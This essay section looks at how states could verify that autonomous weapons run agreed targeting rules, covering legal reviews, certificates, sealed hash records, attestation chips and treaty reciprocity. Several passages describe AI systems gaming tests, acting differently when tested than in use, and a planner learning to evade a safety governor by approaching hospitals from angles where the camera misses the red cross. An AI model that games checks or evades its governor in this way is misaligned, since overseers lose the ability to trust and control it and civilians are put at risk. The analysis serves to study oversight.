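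## How could anyone verify that a weapon runs the agreed rules?

Arms inspectors are good at counting large objects. While the New START treaty was working, the United States and Russia could each inspect the other's nuclear forces up to 18 times a year. Missiles are hard to mistake for anything else and take a long time to build, so an inspector's count will still be about right the next day.

A rule file is hard to inspect. A drone with the agreed rules looks the same as one without them, and an army can copy the file onto a thousand drones in an afternoon or replace it the day after the inspectors leave. Armies also have good reason to keep their software secret, since an enemy who knew a drone's thresholds could exploit them.

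In *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, the physicists Gubrud and Altmann (2013) supported a ban on autonomous weapons and asked how anyone could enforce it. They concluded that inspectors could almost never prove that a remotely controlled drone's software lacked a hidden option to attack on its own, and that states would find the attempt far too intrusive. Gubrud (2014) adds in *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?* that even clearly written software can be very difficult to interpret.

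Inspectors would have to show that a weapon contains the agreed rule file and that nothing else in its software could overrule it. The second task means proving an absence, as verifying a ban does. Gubrud and Altmann took some comfort from the large-scale testing that powerful autonomous weapons would need, because a state that had banned them would struggle to hide it. Under a shared rule set, that testing would be legal, and satellite images could not show whether a drone was being tested with a certainty threshold of 60% or 90%.

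### What a legal review checks

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states to begin a legal review as soon as they study a new weapon, and to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. When diplomats were drafting the Protocol in the 1970s, some states proposed an international body to conduct these reviews. Goussac and Liivoja write in the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Military Artificial Intelligence Capabilities* (2025) that the idea won little support, so each state reviews its own weapons.

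Most states may not be carrying out Article 36 reviews. Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, cites a 2019 estimate that fewer than 20 countries are known to do so, or fewer than one for every eight parties to the Protocol. The true number could be higher, because states usually keep reviews secret. That secrecy also prevents outsiders from telling whether a review involved a year of expert work or only one official's signature, since Article 36 allows a single official to conduct the review.

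The ICRC asks states to share how they review weapons, though not necessarily the results. The UK Government's *UK weapon reviews* (2016) describes a 2015 forum where fourteen states compared their methods. *Progressing the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) reports that government experts presented their national practices again in Geneva in March 2025. Sharing methods helps a country that wants to set up a review process, but a country's enemies learn nothing from it about any particular drone.

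A review can also approve a weapon with conditions. Buchan imagines an autonomous vehicle, armed with a machine gun, that distinguishes combatants from civilians well when it drives slowly over stable ground in good weather, but much less well at speed on rough ground in bad weather. The reviewer would give commanders a checklist. With a shared rule set, engineers could turn some of that checklist into constraints, such as a speed above which the gun doesn't fire.

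Software that keeps changing is hard to review. Lundgren and Wood think armies almost certainly can't do the required testing before using weapons that learn in the field. A network that stops learning before deployment is easier to review because it stays the same. Even then, Buchan warns, good test results that nobody can explain may be "more luck than judgement".

Updates also raise the question of when a reviewed weapon becomes a new one. Goussac and Liivoja compare buying some military AI to buying a service, because the supplier keeps changing it. Buchan would require a new review only after a material change. Making a drone lighter to save fuel wouldn't count, but converting network defence software to attack the enemy's network would. Australia wants reviews to continue throughout an autonomous weapon's life.

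Lowering a drone's certainty threshold from 90% to 80% changes one number in a file, but the drone may then attack people it would not have attacked the day before. By Buchan's test, that should count as a material change, but the government that lowers the threshold also decides whether to call it one. Governments already face this dispute over hardware. When the United States added a steerable tail to its B61 nuclear bomb, critics called the result a new weapon, while the US government called it a modification.

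### Howard's certificates

The B61 example comes from Don Howard, who accepts that states sometimes evade reviews or treat them as a formality. As an earlier section described, he proposes a common standard for each kind of weapon. *In Defense of (Virtuous) Autonomous Systems* also explains how states would show that they had met it. Howard thinks that sharing designs openly would be best but that no government will agree to it. Manufacturers would instead demonstrate their weapons in realistic tests, much as the makers of airliner control systems already do. He expects them to be willing, because they already show off new weapons in videos and at arms fairs. Each state would then certify its own weapons and perhaps file the certificates with the UN or the ICRC.

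A government that filed a certificate would be making a claim that others could later hold against it. The certificate wouldn't prove that the tests were adequate, or that the drones in the depot run the software that passed them.

How much the tests themselves could prove depends on the weapon. Suppose a weapon makes a mistake in 1% of the situations it meets. The chance that it passes 300 varied tests in a row is

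0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 5%.

If a weapon passes 300 tests without an error, that is fairly good evidence that its error rate is below 1%, as long as the tests resemble the battlefield. To show a rate below 0.1%, testers would need about 3,000 error-free tests.

Such testing seems manageable for Howard's missile, which has to tell tanks from passenger cars. Testers could film 20 kinds of vehicle from 8 angles in 5 weather conditions, for a total of 800 scenes, and every government would agree on which ones show a tank. The certificate would cover only the missile's ability to classify vehicles. A commander would still have to make sure that no tank in the area had a surrendering crew on top of it.

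His checkpoint sentry is harder to test. If the 20 vehicles are replaced with 20 kinds of people, each making one of 10 gestures while carrying one of 10 objects, there are 80,000 scenes, and somebody at a real checkpoint will still do something the tests left out. The people in the tests would also be actors who know nobody will shoot them, so they may not move like frightened people.

Governments would also disagree about some of the right answers. If the farmer who planted bombs last week walks up unarmed, the sentry may have to hold its fire under the ICRC's reading of the law but not under the Pentagon's. More test scenes won't settle that disagreement. Howard's scheme could give other countries real information about the missile, but before it could do the same for the sentry, states would have to settle legal disputes they have left open for decades.

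Somebody also has to choose the test scenes. If the testers publish them in advance, manufacturers can train on them, and Anthropic's experiments with language models showed that training on near-copies of a test can improve the score without much improving behaviour elsewhere. If the scenes are secret, rival armies must trust whoever keeps them. A weapon that passes the test may also behave differently afterwards. Volkswagen admitted in 2015 that its diesel cars had run cleaner in emissions tests than on the road. Regulators caught the company because independent researchers had measured the cars in ordinary traffic, but nobody can measure a missile in ordinary use.

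### Sealed records

Gubrud and Altmann gave up on inspecting software and proposed checking attacks instead. Under their treaty, a person would have to select every target, and the army would have to be able to prove it afterwards. The system would work like this:

1. The operator's console records what the operator saw, the commands, and a video of the operator's hands on the controls. Physical keys identify the operator and the responsible commander.
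2. A "glass box", so called because anyone may study its design, turns the record into a hash. This is a short string of characters that no longer matches if anyone alters even one bit of the record. The box adds the time.
3. A second glass box on the weapon notes when it fires and receives the hash from the console.
4. The army keeps the full record. Inspectors from a treaty organisation visit periodically to collect the hashes and check the boxes.
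5. After a suspicious attack, the organisation asks for the record and compares it with the hash.

If the hashes match and the command came before the shot, investigators know that nobody has edited the record and that the weapon was in contact with that console. The army reveals its secrets only for the attack under investigation, and a spy who stole the whole collection of hashes would learn nothing useful. Gubrud and Altmann admit that it is hard to prove that a particular person gave the command. Investigators also can't tell from the record whether the operator thought about the command, because someone who approves 50 targets in ten minutes without looking at them still produces 50 valid records.

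If the same method were used for autonomous weapons under a shared rule set, the record would instead hold the sensor data, the version of the rules, the settings and the result of each check, so that investigators could rerun the checks made during an attack. A government couldn't change the recorded threshold from 60% to 90% after people had been killed.

But a hash shows only that nobody changed the record later. If the drone's software recorded something false, the hash would still match. Many autonomous weapons also blow themselves up on the target, which destroys the glass box. They would have to transmit the hash before impact, and the enemy may be jamming their signals.

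An inquiry also has to start somehow. Gubrud and Altmann would open the records when there was enough evidence of a violation, and Gubrud later suggested adding some random checks. If inspectors opened a random 5% of records and an army broke the rules in 20 attacks, they would have a

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

chance of opening at least one of the 20. That might worry a government, provided it had agreed to let inspectors in during a war.

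### A file can be present and make no difference

Hashes could also help show which rules a weapon has loaded. Many computers already contain a security chip that records a hash of the software at start-up and signs it. An inspector who trusted the chip could confirm that a drone had started with version 8 of the shared rules, without reading the rest of its program. A state could file a hash of the complete program with Howard's certificate. If an enemy then captured a drone and accused its owner of cheating, both sides could compare the captured software with the filed hash. This would also protect the owner, because a captor who had planted different software would have trouble making it match the filed hash.

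In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Mauricio Baker and colleagues study similar tools for treaties on civilian AI, including security features inside AI chips, separate monitoring devices attached to them, and protection for whistleblowers. They focus on sites with thousands of advanced chips, and say that many of the tools don't exist yet or need much tougher testing. Such methods might one day let states confirm how a common targeting network was trained. They would be less help with a drone, which carries its own small computer into places inspectors can't reach. Goussac and Liivoja note that states have no agreed verification regime for military AI.

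Even if the security chip works perfectly and the inspector confirms that a drone has loaded the rule "never attack a hospital", a trained vision network still has to recognise the hospital. If the network misclassifies it as a barracks, the governor applies the rule correctly and permits the attack. Two armies could pass the same inspection with the same rule file and kill very different numbers of patients because one had a worse network.

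Inspectors would also need to know that the drone can't fire without checking the file. Engineers could make this easier to verify by putting the governor in a small separate box and wiring the weapon so that it can't release a missile without the box's signal. The code in the box could be short enough for inspectors to read, and the army could keep its vision and planning software secret. This is probably the best argument for a design like Arkin's over a language model given the rules in plain English, because with the language model an inspector could check little more than the wording of the rules.

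Even the separate box would leave a problem if the planning software had been trained by machine learning. Suppose its training rewarded attacks that the governor approved. The planner might learn to approach from directions where the camera can't see a red cross, because more of those attacks were approved. Nobody would have intended this, and inspecting the files would show nothing wrong. The only way to find out would be to test the whole drone in a great many situations, which brings back the trouble that performance tests have with people.

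### Why obey without an inspector?

Armies mostly follow some rules of war even though no inspectors enforce them. Gubrud and Altmann mention the bans on bullets that expand in the body, fragments that X-rays can't detect, and lasers designed to blind. Armies probably gave up little by obeying those bans, since they had plenty of other ways to fight, but they would give up more by obeying a rule that makes a drone spare a likely enemy.

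In *The Laws of War as an International Institution*, a draft of a later book, the political scientist Morrow (2009) studied when states obey the more burdensome rules. He divided every war between states from the Boxer Rebellion in 1900 to the Gulf War of 1991 into pairs of enemies. With the political scientist Hyeran Jo and a team of assistants, he rated how each side had treated the other on nine issues, including prisoners, civilians and chemical weapons. For example, Germany's treatment of French prisoners in the First World War is one case, and France's treatment of German prisoners is another. The ratings combine the severity and frequency of violations, and rely mainly on historians' work.

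| Compliance | What the side did | Share of 947 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Full | No reported violations | 41% |
| High | Minor violations, or infrequent major ones | 32% |
| Low | Frequent major violations, but some respect for the rule | 21% |
| None | Major violations on a massive scale | 6% |

Enemies tended to comply to a similar degree. In the cases Morrow could compare, both sides had the same level of compliance 54% of the time and were more than one level apart only 7% of the time. He attributes much of this to reciprocity, meaning that each side answers violations with violations and both know it. These responses were stronger when both states had ratified the relevant treaty.

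Joint ratification also seemed to prevent some violations. On the four issues where ordinary soldiers have the least chance to break the rules on their own (chemical and biological weapons, ceasefires, bombing from the air and conduct at sea), both sides complied fully in 57% of cases if both had ratified, against 37% if neither had. This simple comparison doesn't allow for other differences between the cases, but Morrow's fuller statistical analysis also found a modest deterrent effect. His *When Do States Follow the Laws of War?* reports that democracies that ratified a treaty were more likely to comply with it, but that ratification made no difference to the behaviour of other states.

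States rarely showed restraint when the enemy didn't. Morrow found only seven cases in which one side deliberately behaved well while the other committed frequent major violations, and all seven concerned the wounded.

Morrow dated each side's first violation where he could, but his ratings cover whole wars, so they can't show the full sequence of violations and responses. The evidence for many obscure wars is also thin. The best-known illustration is from the Second World War, when about 4% of Western prisoners died in German camps, compared with 57% of Soviet prisoners. *Gaming the Laws of War*, Chilton's review of Morrow's book, presents the difference as a result of the Soviet Union's failure to ratify the treaties on prisoners, but Nazi racial policy would explain much of it on its own.

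Still, one of Morrow's findings is encouraging for a shared rule set. States obeyed the rules on chemical weapons best and the rules on civilians worst. He thinks this is because a soldier can't use gas unless commanders supply it, whereas anyone with a rifle can shoot a civilian. When soldiers break rules on their own, the enemy can't tell whether their government intended it, and retaliation can escalate. A private can't rewrite a drone's rule file either, so if drones took over some of the shooting, a larger share of violations would be decisions by governments, which other governments can deter.

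Deterrence requires the enemy to notice the cheating, though, and a lowered threshold is harder to notice than a gas attack because its effects can look like bad luck. Suppose an honest army's drones hit the wrong target in 10% of attacks, and a cheating army's in 20%. Over 20 attacks, the honest army would make about two wrong strikes and the cheating army about four. But the honest army has a 13% chance of making four or more, so four wrong strikes prove very little. The difference would be obvious after 200 attacks if the enemy could find out what each drone had hit and whether it was a mistake, but by then the cheating army would have made about 20 extra wrong strikes.

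An army that wrongly suspects cheating might lower its own threshold for attacking, and with software it could do so within the hour. Civilians with no say in either army's settings could be killed as a result. Under today's law, a state still has duties to civilians when its enemy breaks the rules, but the Lieber Institute's *Why Reciprocity Refuses to Die* argues that restraint in war depends on mutual expectations even where the legal texts deny it. Sealed records would help even governments that don't trust each other, because an army that had followed the rules could open the record of a disputed attack to prove that it had.

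Morrow's model also predicts that a state that gains from breaking a rule will do so from the first day of the war, since it has no reason to wait. If the first violation comes later, the winning side is more likely to commit it, because one more victory may end the war before the other side can retaliate. Both predictions place the cheating in wartime, so it would be hard to catch a government using the wrong file in peacetime.

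Chilton adds that other states can now learn little about how a country would fight from its ratification of the Geneva Conventions, because every country has ratified them, most of them long ago. A state that chose to adopt the shared rules would give others new information about its intentions, though much less if it joined only because an ally or a customer insisted.

### Armed groups

Morrow left out civil wars, which Chilton notes have been more common than wars between states. Many civil wars involve armed groups that take no part in treaty conferences. International humanitarian law binds these groups too, but nobody would file a certificate for them or expect inspectors to visit their workshops. A group that builds attack drones from commercial parts can leave out the rule file.

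States have some influence over the weapons that groups get from abroad. In Buchan's view, the duty to "ensure respect" for the law requires governments to stop companies on their territory from supplying weapons that can't comply with it. A government that armed a group could also lock the shared rules into the drones it sent, but it couldn't reliably tell whether the rules stayed in place.

Since 2000, the Swiss organisation Geneva Call has persuaded dozens of armed groups to sign a pledge against anti-personnel mines that also commits them to cooperate with monitoring. A group can show a visitor that it has destroyed its mines, but it would find it much harder to show what its drones do. A pledge not to use autonomous weapons, either at all or in towns, would therefore be easier to monitor than a pledge to run version 8 of the shared rules.

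Reciprocity is weaker in these wars when the two sides have different things to lose. If the government lowers its threshold, a group with no drones can't lower its own in response, and may attack the government's civilians instead. A government whose enemy ignores the rules will be tempted to load looser ones, and the enemy probably won't be able to prove it. The government may still keep to the agreed rules if it wants the town's support after the fighting. That incentive doesn't depend on inspectors or on what the group does, but it won't protect a town whose support the government has already given up on.
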